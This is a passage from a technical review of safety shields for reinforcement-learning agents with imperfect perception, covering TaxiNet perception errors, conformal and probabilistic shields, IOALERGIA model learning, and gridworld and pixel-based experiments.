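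A confusion matrix is more informative because it counts, for each true state, how often the classifier gave each possible answer. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed such matrices for TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers sorted the distances into five positions and the headings into three directions, and tested the network on 11,108 images. It gave the correct position for 62% of them and the correct heading for 70%.

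| True position | Images | Classified correctly | Classified as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network is least accurate near the edges of the taxiway, where errors are most dangerous. When an aircraft is at the far left, the network is more likely to answer "centre" than to answer correctly. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training images mostly show aircraft following the line. This could be a general problem for safety, because dangerous situations are rare in data from careful operation. However, the network almost never confused left with right, doing so in 8 of the 7,024 images taken away from the centre.

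Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the matrix to estimate the risk for the whole system. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities computed from it. For example, the network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, so the model uses 0.675 as the probability of classifying a straight heading correctly. They combined this table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, then used a standard program to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees. One such calculation, for 30 steps, took less than a tenth of a second.

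This is encouraging for Tappler and colleagues' conjecture. The size of the table depends on the number of abstract states, not on the number of pixels or the size of the network, so a small model can include perception errors as well as the aircraft's movements. However, the table describes average performance on a particular set of images. The analysis assumes that these images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that the aircraft will encounter the same distribution in use.

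### Errors that last

The least realistic assumption in the 63% calculation is that failures are independent from frame to frame. Fog, a low sun or a dirty lens can affect thousands of frames in a row. Even without these, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next.

Suppose accuracy is still 99% but all the errors fall on 1% of trips. The chance of any error in a trip of 100 frames drops from 63% to 1%. But a trip with errors now has 100 in a row, which is usually much worse. Imagine a car approaching a lorry, with three frames in which braking would still prevent a collision. If the detector misses the lorry in 1% of frames independently, the probability that it misses all three is one in a million. If its errors persist from frame to frame, the probability can be as high as one in a hundred.

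Lasting errors also undermine the safety value, which assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. Driving closer to the lorry is acceptable because the car can brake later, but it will do so only if the detector finds the lorry then. A shield that has the wrong state now is likely to have the wrong state at the next step too, when the calculation assumes that the car will brake.

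Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured this effect for TaxiNet. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They built a separate table of probabilities for each lighting condition and calculated the risk of failure over two consecutive periods of 20 steps. They also calculated it for a pooled model, in which the lighting changes at random at every step.

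| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3% |
| bright, then dark | 32% |
| dark, then bright | 37% |
| dark, then dark | 55% |
| pooled | 31% |

These are the worst cases among starting conditions that put the aircraft on the line and heading straight with at least 90% probability. The pooled model gives ten times the correct risk for a bright taxiway and a little over half the correct risk for a dark one. Like a road model that averages over dry and icy trips, it wrongly treats a lasting condition as if it changed at random with every step.

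Unlike ice, which changes how a car moves, darkness affects an aircraft's safety only by making the network less accurate. A designer who considered only the dynamics would leave lighting out of the abstract MDP, and the shield would then treat a 3% risk and a 55% risk as the same. Working from images can therefore add features to the safety model that a system with perfect sensors would not need. Lighting alone doubles the number of states, and rain, glare and lens dirt could each double it again.

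Watson and colleagues handle conditions that change unpredictably by looking for a limit on the starting risk that holds under every condition. If the aircraft begins a period within the limit and does not fail, it also ends the period within it. If the chance of failure in any period that begins within the limit is at most ε, the chance over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of the conditions. An expert must still list the conditions and collect images for each one. The model also still draws each error independently within a condition, so even the 3% for bright light could be wrong if errors cluster around, say, a patch of worn paint.

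The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet. They used the network's internal activity to derive rules that indicate when its answer is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the test images passed this check, and on those images accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In their model, each new image fails with probability 0.179 regardless of the previous ones, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million. But if an image fails because of fog, the next nine will probably fail as well. The check may still be useful, but the model is likely to understate how often the system would abort.

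### Shields that use the classifier's confidence

A detector with a cut-off at 0.5 discards an obstacle with a probability of 0.49 as well as one with a probability of 0.01, although the first deserves much more caution. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, pass the probabilities to the shield instead. In one of their examples, the agent stands in a grid and a network gives the four neighbouring tiles probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of being on fire. An ordinary shield would round these to one fire and three safe tiles, losing the 0.4 that their shield keeps.

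The shield combines these probabilities with hand-written rules, such as "accelerating with an obstacle ahead causes a crash with probability 0.9". If the network gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then adjusts the agent's policy π to a safer policy π⁺:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

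Suppose the agent is equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is always safe. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The probability of accelerating falls from 50% to about 22%, and that of braking rises to about 78%. The overall probability of staying safe rises from 0.64 to 0.84.

Yang and colleagues prove that this adjustment never makes a policy less safe according to the shield's own model. This guarantee is much weaker than a limit on risk. In the example, the agent still accelerates towards a probable obstacle about one time in five, while the rule of Tappler and colleagues with λ = 0.95 would block the action. Yang and colleagues also penalize unsafe policies during training to make the agent safer.

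They tested the method on images from three simple games, with two versions of each. The agent must avoid fixed fires in Stars, avoid moving fires in Pacman, and stay off the grass in Car Racing. They trained small networks on 2,000 or 3,000 images to recognize the relevant features, until accuracy exceeded 99% on 100 validation images. Even a perfect score on only 100 independent images is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. For comparison, they ran an unshielded agent and an agent with a hard shield modelled on that of Hunt and colleagues. They also tested both shields with exact labels in place of the networks' output. The table shows violations over all of training, averaged over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between games.

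| Game | No shield | Hard shield, exact labels | Hard shield, network labels | Probabilistic shield, exact labels | Probabilistic shield, network labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
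| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In nearly every game, Yang and colleagues' probabilistic shield had fewer violations than their hard shield, which rounds the networks' output. They conclude that rounding harms safety, but it is probably not the main reason for the gap. The gap is about as large with exact labels, which are already 0 or 1 and so lose nothing when rounded. Much of the probabilistic shield's advantage seems to come from the training penalty. With network labels, violations averaged over the six games were 0.55 for the hard shield, 0.33 for the probabilistic shield, and 0.49 for the probabilistic shield without the penalty.

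The networks' errors mattered little, since replacing their predictions with exact labels hardly changed the average for either shield. Information missing from the labels did more harm. In Car Racing, the labels indicate whether there is grass ahead, left or right, but not the car's speed. The hard shield blocked actions as if the car had no momentum, and with exact labels it caused more violations than having no shield. An abstraction that omits something important can do more damage than a network that is wrong 1% of the time, at least in games with such simple graphics.

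Looking further ahead made the shield safer but required it to recognize more tiles. In Pacman, it needs labels for 4, 12, 24 and 40 tiles to look one, two, three and four steps ahead. Violations fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three. With four steps, each evaluation took 27 seconds, and the researchers did not report violations. More labels also leave more room for error. If each of 24 labels were independently correct 99% of the time, all of them would be correct in only 79% of frames.

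### Acting on a set of possible states

The probabilistic shield relies on the network's probabilities being accurate, but a network can assign a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right only 80% of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which does not require accurate probabilities. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

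The method needs calibration images, which are labelled images not used in training. In its standard form, it scores each image as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true state, so a high score means the classifier did badly. It then chooses a cut-off that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. For a new image, the set includes every state whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

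Scarbro and colleagues used 825 of their 5,500 images (15%) for calibration. For 95% coverage, the standard cut-off is the 785th-smallest calibration score. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the combined 826 scores. The probability that it is among the lowest 785 is therefore at least 785/826, or just over 95%. This reasoning works for any classifier, though a poor one produces larger sets.

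The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set. Suppose a classifier gives an aircraft's position as centre with probability 0.70, left with 0.22 and far left with 0.05, and the cut-off admits all three. The shield would permit going straight, left or right from the centre, straight or right from the left, and only right from the far left. Right is the only action permitted in all three states, so the aircraft steers right. A shield that used only the most likely state, centre, would permit all three actions.

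Sometimes no action is safe in every state of the set, for example when the aircraft could be at either edge. Scarbro and colleagues call the agent "stuck" when this happens. A real system would then need a fallback, such as stopping or alerting a person. The agent cannot get stuck under the rule of Tappler and colleagues, which always permits the best available action. Scarbro and colleagues chose a fixed limit on risk instead, because even the best available action can be very dangerous.

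#### What the coverage guarantee promises

The 95% is an average over images. The sets could contain the true state 99% of the time near the centre of the taxiway and 60% of the time at the edges, and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one set omitting the true state in 30 steps would be 79% with 95% coverage and 14% with 99.5% coverage.

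More fundamentally, the shield changes which images the agent receives. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a robot at random on the taxiway. A shielded robot visits some positions more often than others, so its images come from a different distribution and the 95% no longer strictly applies. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for future work.

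For the same reason, they do not prove that their shield is safe when perception is imperfect. They aim to guarantee that each permitted action keeps the risk below the limit with a probability of at least 95%. Even that would assume perfect perception from the next step onwards.

They do prove a result for perfect perception. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most r, and the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

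$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The paper also gives an example in which the risk reaches this bound. The experiments set r to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Even at 0.1, the strictest of these, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the system tested. With r = 0.001, the bound would be about 3%.

#### Crashing less and getting stuck more

The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft, whose camera produced 240-by-320-pixel images. The abstract MDP had 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The shield used a five-step lookahead. Scarbro and colleagues tested coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and compared the results with those of a shield that used only the classifier's top prediction.

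Using sets generally made failures less likely than with the ordinary shield, and higher coverage reduced them further. But higher coverage also meant larger sets, and the agent got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the agent was more likely to complete its run than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to complete its run. Part of the reduction in failures at high coverage therefore comes from runs that ended early, before the agent could fail by leaving the taxiway.

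These results were calculated, not measured by driving the simulated robot. As with TaxiNet, the researchers counted how often each true state led to each set of possible states, and a program used those counts to compute the probabilities of failing and getting stuck. The error at each step is again drawn independently. If errors lasted from one step to the next, a set that omitted the true state would probably omit it again, and the robot could drift off the taxiway while the shield kept permitting the wrong action.

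The method keeps the abstract MDP small, at 15 states for images of 76,800 pixels. However, the shield now takes a set of states as input, and 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty sets. Scarbro and colleagues note that a shield with an entry for every set grows exponentially with the number of states, and they recommend computing entries only for sets that actually occur. Each entry takes little computation, because the shield only has to look up the permitted actions for each state in the set and keep those permitted in all of them.

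## Learning the abstract MDP from experience

A shield that receives the correct label at every step still needs a model of where each action may lead. In many systems, people write these transitions by hand. Tappler and colleagues instead used an algorithm called IOALERGIA to learn the transitions and the states from records of the agent's training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) introduced the algorithm in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*.

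### A tree of recorded behaviour

IOALERGIA starts from traces, each of which lists the labels and actions of one episode in order, such as "no pit nearby", right, "pit on the right", right, "pit". The algorithm arranges all the traces in a tree whose root is the start of every episode. Each branch represents an action and the label that followed it, with a count of the traces that took it. Traces that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. In an example from Mao and colleagues, action α in the starting state led to label B 15 times and to label C 7 times.

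Dividing each count by the total for its action would turn the tree into an MDP, in which α leads to B with probability 15/22, or about 0.68. But this MDP would have a separate state for every history in the data and no state for histories that never occurred. An agent that walks round the same block twice reaches different nodes on each lap, so a fall on the first lap would not affect the risk estimate on the second.

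### Merging nodes with similar futures

To get a smaller model that also covers new histories, IOALERGIA merges nodes whose futures look alike. It only considers pairs of nodes with the same label. For every action and every possible next label, it compares how often that label followed. Suppose that it followed a fraction p₁ of the n₁ tries of the action at one node and a fraction p₂ of the n₂ tries at the other. The nodes pass when

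$$|p_1-p_2|<\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The bound shrinks as the data grow. The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, controls how readily nodes merge. A smaller ε loosens the bound, so more nodes merge and the model is smaller. The algorithm repeats the comparison for the nodes' successors, down to the leaves of the tree.

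If two nodes pass every test, the algorithm merges them and adds up the counts on matching branches. Merging can create loops where the tree had only long paths. A node that fails against every state found so far becomes a new state. When no nodes remain, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get the transition probabilities.

The abstract MDP should be bisimilar to the true model. Dean and Givan's procedure achieves this by splitting the states of a known model, whereas IOALERGIA needs only data. Mao and colleagues state that with unlimited data, IOALERGIA recovers the true model up to bisimulation, provided that the agent keeps trying every action. The true model must also be deterministic in the sense that the current state, the action and the next label together determine the next state.

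They tested IOALERGIA on a simulated slot machine with three reels, where the player chooses which reel to spin next. With four spins per game, the true model had 437 states. From 23,246 games, the algorithm built a tree of 48,373 nodes and merged them into exactly 437 states.

With less data, the test errs towards merging. If the agent never tried an action at one of the two nodes, the comparison for that action passes automatically. Even when the agent has tried the action at both nodes, the test can need many tries to separate them. With ε = 0.05 and observed frequencies that match the true ones, it needs 30 tries at each node if the action causes an accident 0% of the time at one and 50% at the other. If the rates differ by 10 percentage points, it needs about 740 tries at each, and for 5 points about 2,950. A difference of 5 points can decide whether the 2022 shield blocks an action,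 since its threshold is 95% of the best safety value. Until there are enough data, both situations share one pooled accident rate, which is the same error as averaging over dry and icy roads.

von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, give an example. AALpy is the software library that Tappler and colleagues used to run IOALERGIA. The example is a car alarm that should go off when someone opens a locked car. In the faulty version, the system fails 10% of the time to register a closing door while the car is locked. From 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps, IOALERGIA merged too much and got the number of states wrong by one. von Berg and Aichernig then added a rule that states with different lock or door positions must stay separate. The new model had a single mistake, which was to merge the state where the alarm was armed but faulty with the state where it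 worked. Its structure was otherwise right, but it had lost the information about how to reproduce the fault.

### How merged observations turn into extra states

A shield follows its model by matching labels, so each label must identify at most one possible next state after an action. IOALERGIA assumes this form of determinism, but an observation map can easily break it. In the smallest "zigzag" maze of Tappler and colleagues, the tiles at (0, 1) and (1, 1) share the label "terrain c, no neighbouring pit". Moving right leads to slippery ground from (1, 1) but to another ordinary tile from (0, 1). A model with one state for this label would represent the difference as chance.

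The agent's history resolves the ambiguity. Every episode starts at (0, 0), so an agent that has moved up is at (0, 1), and one that has moved up and then right is at (1, 1). The two histories lead to different nodes in the tree, and because the nodes have different futures, IOALERGIA keeps them separate given enough data. The model then has two states with the same label. Adding states based on the history to restore a distinction that the observation map removed is called determinisation.

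Determinisation can produce many more states than the environment has. In the icy road example, with the labels "far", "near" and "crash", suppose 10% of trips are icy. The first time the car brakes from near, its chance of crashing is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If it stops safely, the road is more likely to be dry, and the chance of crashing the next time falls to 2.6%. After two safe stops it is 1.4%, and after three 0.7%. An exact deterministic model therefore needs infinitely many "near" states, one for each number of safe stops, although there are only two kinds of road. Tappler and colleagues compare the effect to belief MDPs, whose states are probability distributions over the situations the agent might be in.

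In practice IOALERGIA would merge most of these states, because with ε = 0.05 it needs about 13,000 visits to each node to tell 5% from 2.6%. More data would not solve the main problem. The car's history is the same on both roads until it first brakes, so the shield could not detect the ice before then, however many states were added.

Other researchers have found both benefits and costs in this effect. In *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, Muškardin and Tappler (2022) give the agent the current state of an IOALERGIA model as an additional observation, which serves as a memory and helps the agent tell apart situations that look identical. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) points out that if the true MDP is not deterministic, IOALERGIA can only learn a deterministic approximation,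 which often has more states.

The approximation can also miss the hidden distinction. Mao and colleagues altered their slot machine so that the second reel had two kinds of bar symbol, which looked the same but affected the other reels differently. When the first two reels showed bars, the chance of a third was 0.30 with one kind and 0.05 with the other. IOALERGIA found the same 437 states as before, although the altered machine had 510, and the chance in its models was between 0.03 and 0.07. If three bars represented an accident instead of a jackpot, these models would understate the higher risk by a factor of at least four.

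### Exploring, learning and rebuilding the shield

Tappler and colleagues ran IOALERGIA repeatedly while the agent trained. Each round had three steps:

1. The agent trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, choosing only from the actions that the current shield permitted. The program stored a trace of each episode.
2. The program replaced the coordinates in all the traces collected so far with abstract observations, dropped the rewards, and ran IOALERGIA to learn a new model from scratch.
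3. It computed safety values from the new model and built the next shield.

There were 30 rounds, or 30,000 episodes in total. The first shield permitted everything, so the agent began as an ordinary unshielded learner.

The learned model often lacks data for some action in some state, so the program has to assume an outcome. During training, Tappler and colleagues assumed that an untried action leaves the agent in the same abstract state. The shield therefore permits the action unless that state is already dangerous. For a shield used after training, they propose assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation. Assuming this from the start would have prevented exploration.

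The loop also breaks a condition of the convergence result. IOALERGIA recovers the true model only if the agent keeps trying every action, but the shield blocks some of them. If a few unlucky falls make a reasonably safe action look dangerous, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

After each step, the shield moves to the successor state whose label matches the new observation. Tappler and colleagues' pseudocode has no rule for a label that the model does not list as a possible outcome. This can happen in practice, as in a small gridworld where the 2021 Baum–Welch paper found observations that IOALERGIA's model could not have produced.

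### Results in 24 gridworlds

The experiments used three kinds of maze in eight sizes each, with 30 repetitions per maze. The agent kept a table of expected rewards for each tile and action. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit and lost half a point per step. After each round, the researchers measured performance over 1,000 test episodes without random exploration.

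In the zigzag mazes, pits alternate between the top and bottom edges, and the direct route crosses slippery tiles beside the pits. Shielded and unshielded agents did about equally well in the three smallest mazes. From the fourth size on, the shielded agents did better on average. In the fourth maze, their average score rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for the unshielded agents. In the two largest mazes, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.

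The zigzag results also varied more between shielded runs than between unshielded ones. Unshielded agents improved faster once they had found the goal. In the largest zigzag maze, the number of falls still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some learned models did not capture the dangers well enough, but did not investigate this.

In the "slippery shortcuts" mazes, the shield made hardly any difference at any size. The agents found safe routes without it, possibly because the best routes run further from the pits.

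Shielding helped most clearly in the "walls" mazes. They have fewer slippery tiles, and these lie further from the best route, so the shield depends less on accurate probabilities. In the three smallest mazes, shielding again made no difference. In the largest, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still did not after 30,000.

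Tappler and colleagues found that the final learned model had slightly more states than the maze had tiles in the three smallest of these mazes. In the larger mazes, it had fewer states than tiles, and the benefit of shielding grew with the difference. They attribute the oversized models mainly to determinisation, but also to limited data.

This is the main experimental support for the idea that a compact safety model becomes more useful as the environment grows. However, the larger mazes are also harder for an unshielded agent, so a shield could help more there regardless of its model's size. The learned models also generally grew with more data, so their size after 30,000 episodes may not be final.

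How much a shield helps also depends on the agent. A tabular agent has to learn about the danger on each tile separately, while one state of the shield's model can cover many tiles, so what the shield learns from a fall in one place can protect the agent in another. A shield might help a neural network less, because the network can already generalize between similar situations, but the maze experiments cannot show whether this is so.

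### Agents that work from pixels

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) tested neural-network agents with learned shields a few months before Tappler and colleagues published their conjecture. Two of their seven tasks used images. In CarRacing, the agent drives round a track using 96-by-96-pixel colour images. In SideWalk, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without stepping into the road, using 80-by-60-pixel colour images. These experiments come closest to a direct test of the conjecture, because the shield received a short abstract observation while the agent received the whole image.

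In CarRacing, the abstract observation specified whether the car was on the road, on the grass or out of the arena, and whether the road ahead was straight or curved left or right. This gives only nine combinations. In SideWalk, it specified where traffic cones appeared in the image, whether the goal was visible, whether there was a wall in the centre of the image, and whether the robot was in the road, in front of a wall or elsewhere. This gives 48 combinations.

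A program computed the features that describe what the car or robot sees by checking the colours of certain pixels in the image, without a trained detector or the simulator's internal state. Waga and colleagues do not say how they determined the position, such as whether the robot was in the road, and it may have come from the simulator. The colour check is an advance on the Seaquest experiment, where all the shield's inputs came from the simulator. But it relies on simple graphics, and a fixed rule about pixel colours would not recognize a road in a photograph taken at dusk.

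To learn the model, they used a variant of RPNI, an older algorithm that also builds a tree and merges nodes. RPNI assumes that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same output, so it needs no statistical test. A single contradictory outcome is enough to keep two nodes apart. RPNI therefore fails on random behaviour, because the same history can produce different outcomes, such as when an action causes a slip one time in ten.

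Waga and colleagues therefore removed all randomness from their tasks except what the shield could observe as a move by the environment. The CarRacing track was the same in every episode and had gentler curves than the original, and the car had only five actions. SideWalk used one of ten random seeds.

They also changed when RPNI merges nodes. The standard version merges them unless the data contain a contradiction. Early in training, this makes many harmless actions look dangerous. The new version merges two nodes only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of actions and outcomes in the data. Like Tappler and colleagues, they permitted untried actions.

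The table shows averages over 30 training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The final reward is the reward of the best policy found in each run.

| Task | Measure | No shield | Learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | Training episodes with spinning | 180 (137) | 42 (67) |
| CarRacing | Final reward | 376 (420) | 622 (347) |
| SideWalk | Training episodes in the road | 374 (386) | 273 (314) |
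| SideWalk | Final reward | 0.93 (0.44) | 0.67 (0.54) |

In CarRacing, the shield reduced undesired episodes, in which the car left the road and kept spinning, by 77%. This difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The shield targeted these episodes indirectly, through a rule against staying off the road for several steps in a row, which often leads to a spin.

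In SideWalk, undesired episodes fell by 27%, but the runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Reward also fell, and that difference is about twice its standard error. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration because merging had made some harmless actions look like dangerous ones. They saw a similar loss of reward in a simple gridworld task with no images.

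They also tested safe padding, which learns an MDP whose states are the agent's own observations, without merging them. It reduced undesired episodes by only 22% in CarRacing, and in SideWalk it had more than the unshielded agent. This suggests that merging helps, although safe padding also differs in how it decides that a state is unsafe.

The CarRacing result is good evidence that a learned shield with a few abstract observations can help an agent that works from pixels. It is weaker evidence that the model is small, because Waga and colleagues do not report how many states their models had, and a model with nine possible labels could still have hundreds of states after merging. They report that the shield raised average training time from 13 minutes to 107 minutes in SideWalk and from about 2.1 hours to 3.5 hours in CarRacing.

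### Updating a shield from interval estimates

Brorholt and colleagues (August 2026) allow random environments but assume more knowledge. Their program is given the states and the possible transitions, so it doesn't have to determine which nodes to merge. It computes a range for each transition's probability from the agent's experience, and every 1,000 episodes it updates the ranges and rebuilds the shield.

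By default, the shield assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges. It permits an action if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets this limit, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. The default estimator starts with a wide range for each probability and narrows it as data arrive, but without a statistical guarantee. The researchers also tested ranges with a guarantee and single-value estimates.

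They used five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each experiment 100 times. As in the 2022 gridworlds, the agent kept a table and received the state directly. The biggest improvements came in two tasks where danger paid well:

| Task | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
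| Gravity | adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a hidden risk. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. In gravity, the adaptive shield was about as safe as a shield given the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. With the guaranteed intervals, which need more data to narrow, the final policy had no unsafe episodes, but its reward was −2.56.

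The horizon also affected both safety and reward. In crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer did not keep the agent off the dangerous road, and the final policy was as unsafe as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, the risk was zero. In gravity, raising the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. Tappler and colleagues' two-step horizon worked in mazes where danger was always close by, but it would miss a risk like that in crossroads.

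A cautious shield can also limit the data the agent collects. It blocks actions with too little data as well as those known to be dangerous, because both have a high worst-case risk. Once the shield has found one acceptable route, the agent stops trying others. To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. In two of the five environments, agents that always obeyed the shield missed better routes.

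Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and frequent visits had narrowed the probability ranges along it. Other routes looked worse only because the agent had less data on them, so the shield kept it on the first route. A shield that assumed the best probabilities within those ranges let the agent explore more and find safer routes.

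### Whether accidents have to come first

One objection to all these methods is that a program cannot learn about a danger from data in which nothing went wrong. Tappler and colleagues' shield permits untried actions, so the agent has to fall into at least one pit before the model contains any. This is acceptable in a game, but for a car or a surgical robot, the first accident may be the one the shield was supposed to prevent.

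Merging situations is a partial answer. Waga and colleagues argue that once the learner has merged two situations, an action that caused harm in one is blocked in the other before the agent tries it. The number of accidents then depends on the number of abstract states, not on the size of the environment. With four neighbouring tiles, there are 32 combinations of a pit pattern and a move that leads straight into a pit. If each label had exactly one state, an agent on non-slippery ground would have to fall at most 32 times per type of terrain, however many pits the maze had. Determinisation weakens this argument because it can split one label into many states that each need their own data. Merging the wrong situations can also lower the reward, as the results in SideWalk suggest.

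The observation map also matters here because a label such as "pit on the right" already identifies the hazard. The agent only has to learn what happens when it moves towards the pit. A person who can provide such labels could often list the forbidden moves too, in which case learning mainly adds the less obvious risks, such as how likely the agent is to slip from a particular tile.

Another answer is to collect the accidents in a simulator, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does, but this works only as well as the simulator matches reality. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds an interval MDP and a shield from a fixed dataset of existing records, so the agent does not act in the real environment until it has finished learning. The method requires knowing which states are unsafe and, like that of Brorholt and colleagues,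 which transitions are possible. It avoids new accidents, but it can estimate the risk of an action well only if someone has already taken that action often enough.

Knowledge of the possible transitions partly answers the objection as well. If the program knows that an action can lead to a crash, it can treat the action as risky before any crash occurs. When the possible transitions are unknown, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If this minimum is 1% and the error allowance for each interval is 0.1%, an action must lead to the same state on each of its first 757 tries before the program can conclude that no other outcome exists. If a crash is possible, the agent will probably have several in that many tries.

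The accidents are unnecessary if a program can derive the model from the environment's rules. Pranger and Könighofer's library does this for its gridworlds, so the shield is ready before the agent takes its first step. In one of their examples, they build the shield on the assumption that an opponent will make the most dangerous moves, so the agent does not have to get caught to learn how to avoid it. This works only if the rules already exist in a form the program can translate, as they do for a gridworld but not for a street filmed by a camera.

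## Learning the abstract states themselves from images

In the methods described so far, people supplied at least the learner's labels, such as "pit on the right" or "road ahead curves left". In the hardest case for the conjecture, people supply neither the abstract states nor the observation map. A program receives images, actions and some signal that an accident has happened, and has to work out which images belong to the same abstract state.

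Suppose a car's camera produces greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and in one image in a thousand a brick lies on the road just ahead. The brick covers 6 by 6 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, and driving over it causes a crash. A shield needs an abstraction that puts images with the brick in different states from images without it. Whether a program learns such an abstraction depends mostly on which information in the images its training objective rewards it for keeping.

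### Clustering an agent's observations

Some of the authors of the 2022 conjecture took a first step a year later. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, introduced CASTLE, a method that finds abstract states by grouping similar observations. It works in five steps:

1. An already trained agent plays 2,500 episodes, and the program records every observation and action.
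2. The program reduces each observation to a few features. The automatic version uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of inputs that best predict the agent's actions. In the semi-manual version, a person proposes features and checks that they predict the actions about as well as the full observation does.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the reduced observations into a fixed number of clusters, putting each observation with the nearest cluster centre. The cluster's number becomes the abstract observation. The program also labels the start of each episode and marks whether it ended well or badly.
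4. IOALERGIA learns an MDP from these sequences of labels and actions.
5. The program computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in the learned MDP, plays 50 more episodes with it, and learns the MDP again from all the data. It does this 15 or 25 times.

CASTLE was tested on four standard control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), landing a rocket, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. The table shows averages over five runs.

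| Task | Inputs | Features | States in learned MDP | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | semi-manual | 472 | −113 ± 41 |
| Acrobot | 6 | automatic | 482 | −156 ± 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | semi-manual | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | automatic | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | all inputs | 363 | −136 ± 28 |
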